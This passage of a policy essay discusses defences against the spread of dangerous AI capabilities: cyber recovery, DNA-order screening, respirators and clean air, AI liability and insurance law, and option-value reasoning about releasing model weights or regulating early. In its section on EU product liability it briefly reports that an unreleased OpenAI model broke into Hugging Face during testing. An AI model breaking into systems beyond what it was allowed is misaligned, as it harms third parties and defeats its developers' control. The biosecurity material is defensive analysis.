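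Fast recovery can offset a large rise in cyberattacks. Suppose a hospital suffers one serious attack every five years and loses its systems for 30 days each time, an average of 6 days a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks, the average rises to 12 days. If the hospital can also restore its systems within 5 days, the average falls to 2 days. The hospital can copy its data quickly and fairly cheaply, but learning to restore everything in 5 days takes longer, because staff have to practise and will find that some systems depend on others that nobody had backed up.

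A recovery plan may not need any technology. In November 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, took some systems offline after a cyber incident and gave businesses more time to file reports with it. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) does not describe the incident as an AI attack, but the same response would work for one. Plans also have to cover what an organisation needs from others. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

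### Screening DNA orders

Someone who designs a pathogen with an AI model still needs physical DNA to make it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse (2023)* therefore recommends checking DNA orders, at the point where a digital design becomes physical. The check works the same way whether the design came from a closed model, a stolen one or a textbook.

In 2006, experts first recommended screening all DNA synthesis. Screening was still voluntary eighteen years later, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, accounted for an estimated 80% of the world's production, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis (2024)*.

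Screening that covers 80% of production stops fewer than 80% of attackers, because they can try several suppliers. If each order had an independent 20% chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't screen, someone who placed five orders would have a 67% chance of finding one (1 − 0.8^5). Covering the last 20% could therefore be worth more than covering the first 80%, and suppliers should report suspicious orders as well as refuse them.

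Cost is one obstacle to screening DNA orders. Having people review doubtful orders becomes relatively more expensive as the volume of orders grows, and a company that pays for careful screening competes with companies that don't. The 2024 paper proposes an automated system that uses cryptography to compare orders with a list of hazards without revealing either, and certificates that let approved laboratories order dangerous sequences. A legal requirement for all companies to screen would address the competitive disadvantage. A 2023 American executive order required federally funded researchers to use screened DNA, but President Trump revoked it after taking office in January 2025.

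### Defences that need not know the pathogen

Screening depends on recognising what is dangerous. Monitoring, masks and clean air can work against pathogens that nobody has seen before.

Pathogen monitoring means looking for unusual genetic material in sewage, travellers or hospital patients. It is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found three weeks sooner has about one-eighteenth as many cases (2^(21/5) ≈ 18). The early warning helps only if health officials have the authority and the means to respond, and act on it.

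Protective equipment lets essential workers keep services running while everyone else stays at home, but it is hard to supply enough. If 10 million workers each need one disposable respirator a day for six months, a country needs 1.8 billion, which would cost $1.8 billion at an assumed price of $1 each. Giving every worker one reusable respirator with spare filters, at an assumed $30 per worker, would cost $300 million and take up far less warehouse space.

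Ventilation and filters remove airborne pathogens from a room, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates them. In a well-mixed room, the level of pathogen in the air is inversely proportional to how quickly it is cleared. If ventilation changes the air twice an hour and new filters add the equivalent of four more changes, the level falls to a third. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary colds and flu, which gives building owners some reason to pay for it before any attack. It gives less protection to two people talking face to face. Portable filters can be installed within days, but refitting a country's schools and hospitals would take years.

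Vaccines have to match the pathogen, at least for now, so they can't be finished in advance. In January 2020, researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. Governments can shorten that delay by preparing designs for whole families of viruses, keeping factories ready and agreeing in advance how to run the trials. Toner also suggests investing in treatments that work against many pathogens.

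### Lead times against a buffer of months

All of these defences are useful after capabilities spread, but many still have to be started early. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned of a narrow "defenders' window" before AI-powered attacks became more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Some of these companies sell the defences they were calling for, but the arithmetic supports their warning.

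The table shows how many months people would lack the full defence after the capability spread. It assumes a buffer of five months, roughly the time between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. For respirators, it also assumes a single factory making a million a day.

| Defence and its lead time | Work starts when the capability spreads | Work starts when it first appears | Work starts a year before it appears |
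|---|---|---|---|
| Installing an existing software repair: 43 days | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Updating DNA screening for AI-designed proteins: about 2 years | 24 | 19 | 7 |
| Repairing Anthropic's reported flaws at the autumn pace: 43 months | 43 | 38 | 26 |
| Making 1.8 billion respirators: 59 months | 59 | 54 | 42 |

Only the first of the four fits inside the buffer. The others need either forecasts good enough to justify spending before any model has the capability, or enough extra capacity to finish sooner. Twelve factories would make the respirators in about five months if they already existed.

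Partial progress still helps. Five months of production from one factory would supply the 10 million workers for 15 days, and each repaired software flaw leaves attackers one fewer to use. This favours starting with the most exposed people and the most widely used programs, where early work brings the most protection.

### What stronger attackers can wear down

A defence that survives the spread of one capability may still fail when the next one spreads. Defences that must distinguish attacks from ordinary activity are the most vulnerable. Training staff to spot clumsy phishing emails helps less when a model writes fluent ones, and the DNA screening software that missed redesigned toxins had worked well enough until AI could redesign them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* recommends that future screening predict a protein's structure and compare it with the structures of known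 harmful proteins. That screening would have to keep improving along with the design tools.

Layered defences can also weaken faster than people expect. If an intruder has a 50% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 12.5%. If a better model raises the chance for each layer to 80%, the chance of getting past all three rises to 51%.

Physical barriers hold up better as capabilities spread. An air filter removes particles regardless of who designed the virus they carry, and no AI model can reach a disconnected backup disk. Attackers can still get around these barriers. A criminal who expects the victim to have backups may threaten to publish the stolen data instead, and air filters don't stop a pathogen that spreads through food.

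The relative advantage between attackers and defenders, which researchers call the offence-defence balance, can shift either way when both sides get the same tool. If a program has ten serious flaws, an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. A defender with a 90% chance of finding each flaw has a 35% chance of finding all ten. If the chance of finding each flaw rises to 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90%. Better search therefore helps defenders most when it finds almost every flaw and they can install the repairs.

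Biology looks less favourable to defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Designing a pathogen and designing a vaccine may draw on the same knowledge, but the vaccine then has to be tested, manufactured and given to millions of people.

### How little anyone has tested

The same report finds little concrete evidence on how well these defences work against AI-related harms. Most of its examples come from older risks, and many measures are at an early stage or have had no systematic evaluation.

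The older risks offer some encouragement. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped. But that progress took decades, and each crash was small enough for society to learn from it and carry on. An engineered pandemic would not let society learn gradually in this way. Exercises and ordinary outbreaks are the nearest substitute, so governments should measure how their defences perform in them.

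Money is also short. Britain's AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems, whereas private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Those grants are a small part of what the world spends on resilience, and the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include it. Still, a safer power grid benefits everyone, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Governments can change that with tax credits or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

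### Restrict, delay or adapt

Because the evidence is so thin, people disagree about whether defences should come first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments and developers should keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious actors (non-proliferation). They propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Their case is strong if a single attack could kill millions of people, because it would then be too dangerous for even a few malicious actors to have the capability.

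Toner replies that such a policy would become more invasive and less effective as the capability got cheaper, and she supports delay only to give defenders time. She also finds that many people who call for non-proliferation want a delay of only a year or two, so the two sides often disagree less in practice than in public. The disagreement matters in practice if the delay ends before the defences are ready.

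Her own position is also weakest here, as she admits. The buffer may be too short, or the operators of critical infrastructure may be unable to change in time. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If several threats arrived together within a few years, she would be pessimistic about society's chances.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites one of their reasons, that restricting a model tends to block good uses as well as bad ones because both rely on the same capabilities. A model that can't discuss viruses, for example, is of little use to a vaccine researcher. The best reply is that resilience can't take priority where there is no affordable defence, which may be the case for a contagious virus that nobody can vaccinate against, or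 for attacks on old industrial equipment that would cost too much to replace.

Even then, restriction only delays the risk. If an attack had a 5% chance of happening each year once the capability had spread, holding it back for two years would avoid a risk of about 10%, but the 5% annual risk would still apply after that. That delay is valuable, and it justifies stricter limits in biology than in hacking, where repairs and backups already work. A longer-term plan has to rely on physical defences that still work when attackers can download the capability. DNA suppliers can refuse an order even when no vaccine exists, and respirators and clean air can slow an outbreak that nobody knows how to cure.

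## Using liability and insurance after harm has occurred

Some attacks will get past every patch, filter and screening rule. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, compensates the victims and gives companies a reason to take care beforehand.

Liability keeps only part of its value after a capability has spread. A legislature that acts two years after a model is published can still arrange compensation for future victims, but it has missed the chance to prevent harm by influencing the decision to publish.

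### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Under a negligence rule, victims must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Courts often compare the cost of a safeguard with the expected harm it would have prevented. If a $2 million safeguard would have cut the expected harm by $5 million, leaving it out was probably negligent. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if its model causes harm.

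Under strict liability, people have to pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbour who has to pay for your injuries when rubble from their dynamite hits you. American law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous", and Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. Victims would not have to reconstruct what happened inside a laboratory. The developer would also be liable for harm that reasonable precautions fail to prevent, so it would have a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require.

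Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation in order to punish and deter, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tort law, which governs these liability claims, almost certainly already applies to AI developers for at least some harms. But tort law differs between American states, and unless legislatures pass laws to clarify it, courts will settle the details case by case. A developer deciding today whether to release a model can therefore only guess what it might owe if the model causes harm.

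### When liability works better than regulation

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation.

- Liability works better when companies know more about their own risks than a regulator does, because it leaves them to choose the precautions.
- Regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay.
- Regulation also works better when the people responsible may never face a lawsuit, for instance because the harm appears years later or has an unclear cause.
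- Liability is usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after harm while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

AI developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth, and publishing a model makes it harder to trace who misused it. Shavell concluded that combining liability and regulation is often best, and frontier AI looks like such a case.

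Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay damages "judgment-proof". Suppose a firm worth $10 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but bankruptcy limits the firm's own loss to $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would rationally spend at most that much to remove a risk that society should pay up to $10 billion to remove.

Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the firm runs out of money whether or not the victims have to prove fault. A richer firm has a better incentive to prevent harm. One worth $500 billion would value the same risk at $5 billion, half its true size.

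### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a model caused an accident small enough for its developer to afford the damages, and the same conduct also risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* combines this with strict liability. By February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk on the framework, Weil had added compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

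A simple calculation shows why the insurance matters. Suppose the $10 billion firm's model also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident. The firm is ignoring $9.9 billion of the expected harm from the catastrophe. To make it take that harm into account, the court would have to add $9.9 billion divided by 10%, or $99 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident. The firm couldn't pay this either. The award would also be 1,980 times the compensation, far outside the range the Supreme Court expects. Punitive damages alone work better when the accidents are frequent, the possible catastrophe is smaller or the company is very rich.

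*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and would require a change in doctrine affecting all of tort law. Courts and juries would also have to estimate how closely the accident before them was related to a disaster that had not happened, so developers would receive a noisy signal about what to fix.

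A developer might also work hard to prevent small, visible accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but it requires another estimate that a jury is poorly placed to make.

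Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. That argument is strong for harms a developer can pay for, but the stopgap view seems closer to the truth for harms that would bankrupt the developer, unless someone else guarantees payment.

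### What insurers add

An insurer can guarantee some of the compensation for harm. Because it will have to pay for accidents, it also has reasons to charge careless customers more, inspect a company before covering it, and exclude practices it considers too risky. These measures affect conduct before any harm occurs.

If the law required the $10 billion firm to carry $200 billion of cover, the premium for a 1% risk would be $2 billion, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. Safeguards that halved the risk would save the firm $1 billion, whereas without insurance they would be worth only $50 million to it.

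It is hard to find an insurer to sell that much cover. Insurers do well when they have many customers whose losses are independent. If 10,000 hospitals each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, an insurer covering them all can expect to pay about $1 billion a year and will rarely pay more than $1.3 billion. If the hospitals all use the same AI system, and the risk is instead a 1% chance a year of a flaw that hits them all, the average cost is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in a bad one. It has to hold enough capital for the bad year or stay out of the market.

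Insurers also have no past catastrophes to base premiums on. If they charge careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance can even weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer bears the loss.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced both problems in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a scheme that now has two layers. Each operator buys private insurance for roughly the first $500 million of damage. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. The two layers together provide around $16 billion. Above that, the industry owes nothing and Congress decides whether to provide more money.

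*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences" up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim against only the developer and not others in the supply chain. The cap gives insurers a known maximum loss, and exclusivity means they don't have to insure the same accident several times. The cap should be well above what the developer could pay by itself, to limit the judgment-proof problem.

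The nuclear insurance pool is only a partial precedent for AI. There are more than 90 American power reactors but few frontier developers, so ten developers would each have to promise $1.6 billion to match the nuclear pool. Today's largest AI companies could afford that, but $16 billion would cover only 1.6% of a $1 trillion disaster. Unlike a reactor, a model can also be copied, and someone who never paid into the pool could cause an accident with the copy.

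For losses beyond what private insurance covers, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on risk. The premium would give developers a clearer signal than punitive damages, provided that officials can price the risk accurately. Even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe, as the paper concedes, so no form of liability can replace prevention in that case.

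### Cover and exclusions in 2025 and 2026

Few traditional insurance policies mentioned AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses involving it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far. But those losses were not catastrophes, and insurers can change a policy's wording at renewal, usually once a year.

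Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By September, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) described a wider withdrawal and proposed ways for the government to help a market develop. In October, the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that AI exclusions could create uncertainty, according to a headline in Insurance Journal.

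Other insurers have started to sell specialised cover. In 2025, for example, the start-up Armilla launched policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay out when an AI tool performs badly and someone sues the company using it. Such products give insurers experience of pricing ordinary AI failures, but they come nowhere near covering an engineered pandemic.

If a government waits for more loss data before requiring insurance, insurers may use the same data to exclude the risk. So a government that wants compulsory cover probably has to negotiate with insurers before a serious accident, while they still think one is unlikely.

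### How much liability would make racing developers wait

Competition gives developers another reason to ignore a catastrophe. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π, in which case the leader wins a prize worth V and the follower gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

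Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A rival suffers the catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so D cancels when it compares the two. It will race as soon as V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be.

If the leader alone must pay a private liability P when deployment fails, it waits until V reaches (I + (1 − π)P)/π. In an invented example, deployment costs $100 billion, has a 90% chance of going safely, and would cause $10 trillion of harm if it failed.

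| Private liability | Prize large enough to start the race |
|---|---|
| None | $111 billion |
| $1 trillion | $222 billion |
| $10 trillion | $1.22 trillion |

Deployment is worth its full expected cost, including that of a possible catastrophe, only when the prize exceeds $1.22 trillion. The private liability therefore has to equal the entire $10 trillion. Tan also gives a general formula for the required liability, but it yields zero for a winner-takes-all race, which contradicts the equations it comes from. Under those equations, the required liability falls if the loser keeps part of the prize, to about $7.25 trillion if the loser's share is 20%.

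No company has that much money, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Tan also models the racers as states, which no court could force to pay. Tan suggests escrow accounts, catastrophe bonds or collateral, which set money aside before deployment. Smaller sums still help, since $1 trillion of liability doubles the prize needed to start the race. But liability only deters the leader if it expects to pay when it decides whether to deploy. In Tan's model, a limited disaster that convinces both racers that D is large would not slow them down unless it also led to a change in who pays.

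### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal liability law written for frontier AI, but Congress has several proposals. One is the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act would include civil penalties, which go to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

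Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the liability rule is one of them, that delay alone would be more than three times as long as the roughly five-month gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

The other proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill (text on congress.wiki), a victim who alleges a defective design would generally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, which is hard for anyone who hasn't seen how the company trained its model.

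*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September considered giving AI companies a duty of care and overriding state AI laws. Most tort claims go through state courts, so a broadly worded override could remove more liability than the new duty added. States have not always insisted on liability either. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how California's lawmakers gave up liability provisions in their 2025 law after lobbying by the technology industry.

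The European Union went further in 2024, when it updated its 1985 product liability rules. Member states must apply the new version from 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose agent mistakenly makes a large payment would have to rely on other law.

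The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date, and they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a modified model would therefore often fall outside them. The rules are also hard to apply to a model that causes harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses harm during testing and the gaps left when the European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are now arguing over whether to revive that directive, and that even the centrist parties disagree.

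Courts have begun to apply existing liability rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot company for her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided the claims. The case also involved a known company running its own service, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after an attack with a downloaded model.

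### Suing after a model has spread

Someone harmed by such an attack might have nobody worth suing. The attacker may be anonymous or penniless, and the person who removed the model's safeguards may have used a pseudonym. The original developer is easier to find, but it could argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. Even a victim who won might struggle to collect from a company with all its assets in another country.

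Evidence also becomes harder to find as capabilities spread. The developer of a closed model can search its records for a user who asked the model for help with an attack, unless it has deleted those records to protect customers' privacy. When attackers run a model on their own computers, records exist only if the attackers keep them.

Without records, a claim can fail because the victim can't prove who caused the harm. Suppose investigators know an attacker used one of four equally capable open-weight models but can't tell which. Each developer has a 25% chance of being responsible, and a civil claimant normally has to show a probability above 50%. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court relaxed this requirement for patients who could not identify which manufacturer had made the drug that harmed them. It let them recover damages from several manufacturers in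 proportion to market share. But nobody can measure the market share of a model that people copy from each other, so a court would need another way to divide the damages.

New duties also rarely apply to past conduct. One exception is the American Superfund law of 1980, which made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped years earlier. The law raised money for clean-ups, but it could not prevent dumping that had already happened.

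*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, proposes a model law that would make a frontier developer strictly liable for harm such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A developer that publishes weights would remain liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Victims could sue the developer even when the attacker is unknown, and the liability would discourage careless publication. Developers could no longer use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies.

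But the proposal covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and by Anthropic's account most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer. The five-year limit also leaves a gap, because a downloaded model can still do harm after that. A longer period would be harder to insure. The proposal, as the institute summarises it, doesn't require insurance, so a developer might not have the money to pay damages.

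Liability has several separate parts, and they lose different amounts of value when they arrive late:

| Part | If adopted after the capability has spread | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for future victims | Still useful if someone can pay | A rule on who pays and for which losses |
| Liability for publishing weights | Affects only later releases | Clear notice before the developer decides |
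| Records of training, testing and use | Useless for events nobody recorded | A duty to keep them, with limits to protect privacy |
| Insurance, escrow or a shared pool | Possible only if insurers and developers still agree | Money set aside before the accident |
| Claims against foreign developers | Depends on assets within a court's reach | A local representative or a deposit as a condition of doing business |

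Record-keeping is probably the easiest of these to introduce early, because lawmakers can require it without first agreeing on who should pay. The records would also make later cases easier to decide, whichever liability rule lawmakers choose. Publishers of open weights can't log what happens on other people's computers, so they would keep their training and safety-test records instead.

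## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Lawmakers can repeal a record-keeping rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but a developer can't take back published weights or recover the money it spent on a secure data centre. Anyone facing a choice that can't be undone has to ask whether it would be better to wait until people know more.

Economists have studied this question since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions with irreversible effects, such as developing a natural area. If a landowner will soon learn how valuable a forest is, waiting lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to clear it. Clearing it now gives up that chance, because they can't get the same forest back. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this loss, since it recommends clearing whenever the expected gains exceed the expected losses. The value of keeping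 a choice open until more is known is called option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it matters even to someone who cares only about average results.

### Releasing a model now or next year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model's weights brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of 80 in the second period. Releasing the weights now has an expected value of 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 4, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release.

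The developer could instead keep the model closed for one period, find out whether it is dangerous, and publish it only if it is safe. Waiting gives up the first period's 10 but avoids the loss, and leaves an 80% chance of earning 10 in the second period. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice that of releasing now.

This result depends on the assumptions that the test is free and always right, that the developer acts on its outcome, and that nobody steals the model or publishes an equally dangerous one in the meantime. It also depends on counting a benefit next period as much as one today. If the developer gave the second period less than about 71% of the weight of the first, releasing now would be better.

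### Two measures of option value

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how they are related. Quasi-option value, introduced by Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never.

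In the example, if a developer waited but learned nothing, releasing the model in the second period would be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so it would keep the model closed and get 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 0 = 8. If the developer had to choose now or never, it would release now and get 4, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 8 − 4 = 4.

The developer would pay up to 8 for the test if a regulator had already banned release in the first period, but at most 4 if the developer were free to release today.

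The table shows how the two values change with the chance that the model is dangerous.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Wait and test | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 9 | 7 | 0 | Release now |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 40% | −12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Wait |

A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. In Traeger's account, the value of releasing now should be compared with the quasi-option value plus what a later release would be worth without learning anything. At a 10% chance of danger, learning would be worth 7 to a developer that had to wait, and a later release without learning would be worth 2. Releasing now is worth 12, which is more than the total of 9, so the developer should release now. The Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use as a rule because waiting is better whenever it is positive.

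Sources use the names for option values differently, which can cause confusion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for a formula that matches Traeger's Dixit–Pindyck value. Anyone quoting an option value should therefore say what it compares.

In this example, option value changes the decision only when the chance of danger is between about 14% and 25%. Below that range the developer should release now, and above it ordinary cost-benefit analysis is already enough to justify not releasing. So estimating the chance and size of the harm well is usually more important than calculating the option value precisely. The OECD chapter describes a similar finding from Costa Rica, where option value justified protecting more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forest's value.

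### When delay is the step that nobody can undo

Delay, like action, can be irreversible, particularly for a time-limited measure such as weight security. Option value, which is usually cited as a reason to wait, can therefore also be a reason to act now.

Suppose that securing a model costs 4, which the developer can't recover. The model again has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the theft of a dangerous model would cause a loss of 80. If the developer waits to find out whether the model is dangerous, it pays for security only if the model is, but a thief then has a 25% chance of getting the weights before the security is ready. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (4 + 0.25 × 80) = 4.8, so paying 4 now is better.

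This answer is easy to reverse. If security costs 8, waiting has an expected cost of 5.6 and becomes the better choice. Waiting is also better if security costs 4 but the chance of theft is only 10%. In general, with a chance of danger p, a cost C, a chance h that the harm happens during the delay, and a loss L, acting now is better when:

(1 − p) × C < p × h × L

The left side is the money the developer expects to waste by acting too early, and the right side is the harm it expects from acting too late.

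Climate policy involves the same conflict. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours cutting emissions early, but a power company can't recover the money it spends on new equipment, which favours waiting. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) finds that any chance of reaching a point where climate damage can't be reversed adds to the value of acting early.

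Neither acting now nor waiting is better in general. In a model by the economist Robert Pindyck, more uncertainty about the future cost of pollution damage is a reason to delay. But Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider uncertainty about how much pollution will build up. They find that society should cut emissions immediately if this uncertainty is large enough, but find no simple rule when it is small. The answer can therefore depend on the kind of uncertainty, so knowing that a measure, or the harm it prevents, is irreversible isn't enough to decide whether to act now.

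Sometimes the decision is easy. Saphores and Carr show that if pollution is rising and cutting it is cheap, waiting has no value, even without any uncertainty. Similar reasoning applies to cheap defences such as offline backups.

MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how much an action's effects would fade on their own and how much people could undo them. A regulator can reset a compute threshold fairly easily if the law allows it. Repealing a statute is harder, and companies can't recover the money they have already spent complying with it.

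### Regulating later or preparing now

Two rival arguments in the debate over AI legislation use option value. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *The Value of Waiting* that regulators have an option much like a company's option to invest. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they understand the problem better. Passing a law too early risks getting it wrong and uses up some of that flexibility.

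Rinehart thinks the government can wait because it already has many tools. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention. He admits that companies face legal uncertainty while the government keeps its options open, which is one reason some of them ask for regulation.

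There is good evidence that early laws can miss their targets. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Updating the threshold would have required another bill.

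Rinehart's argument is weaker where the harm is irreversible, since product recalls and court cases usually follow the harm. Detection also depends on the government having access to information and people who can interpret it.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years.
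- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the necessary institutions takes years.

The last assumption is the main difference from Rinehart, who assumes the government already has the option to regulate. In Winter and Bullock's view, a government doesn't really have that option unless it has hired experts, set up secure ways to share information and obtained legal authority. The months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 would have been far too short to create a competent regulator from nothing.

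They recommend starting with measures that place little burden on companies, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and government testing of models. By their estimate, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They also recommend government standards for securing model weights, so that delaying a dangerous model's release remains an option.

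A law can also remove options. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have found it hard to reverse such a ban or replace the state laws with something better, because it passes so few laws. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023.

One objection is that officials with new powers may use them too soon. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could turn those against its opponents. A reader of a shorter version of the argument by Bullock (2026) commented that it is also difficult to decide when to use the powers at all.

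Their view on spending is harder to accept. They say governments should spend almost without limit, because a small chance of improving such an important transition would be worth even a 95% chance of wasting the money. That reasoning could justify nearly any measure, and it doesn't help a government choose between measures that need the same scarce experts.

Still, the case for preparing is stronger than the case for waiting, at least for gathering information, which requires few resources and takes a long time to do well. Rinehart's warning applies better to detailed technical rules in statutes, which are hard to change.

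### How fast to go while learning

A government can limit a technology without banning it. Several economic models address how quickly society should adopt a risky technology while it is still learning about the dangers. Their results differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how society learns.

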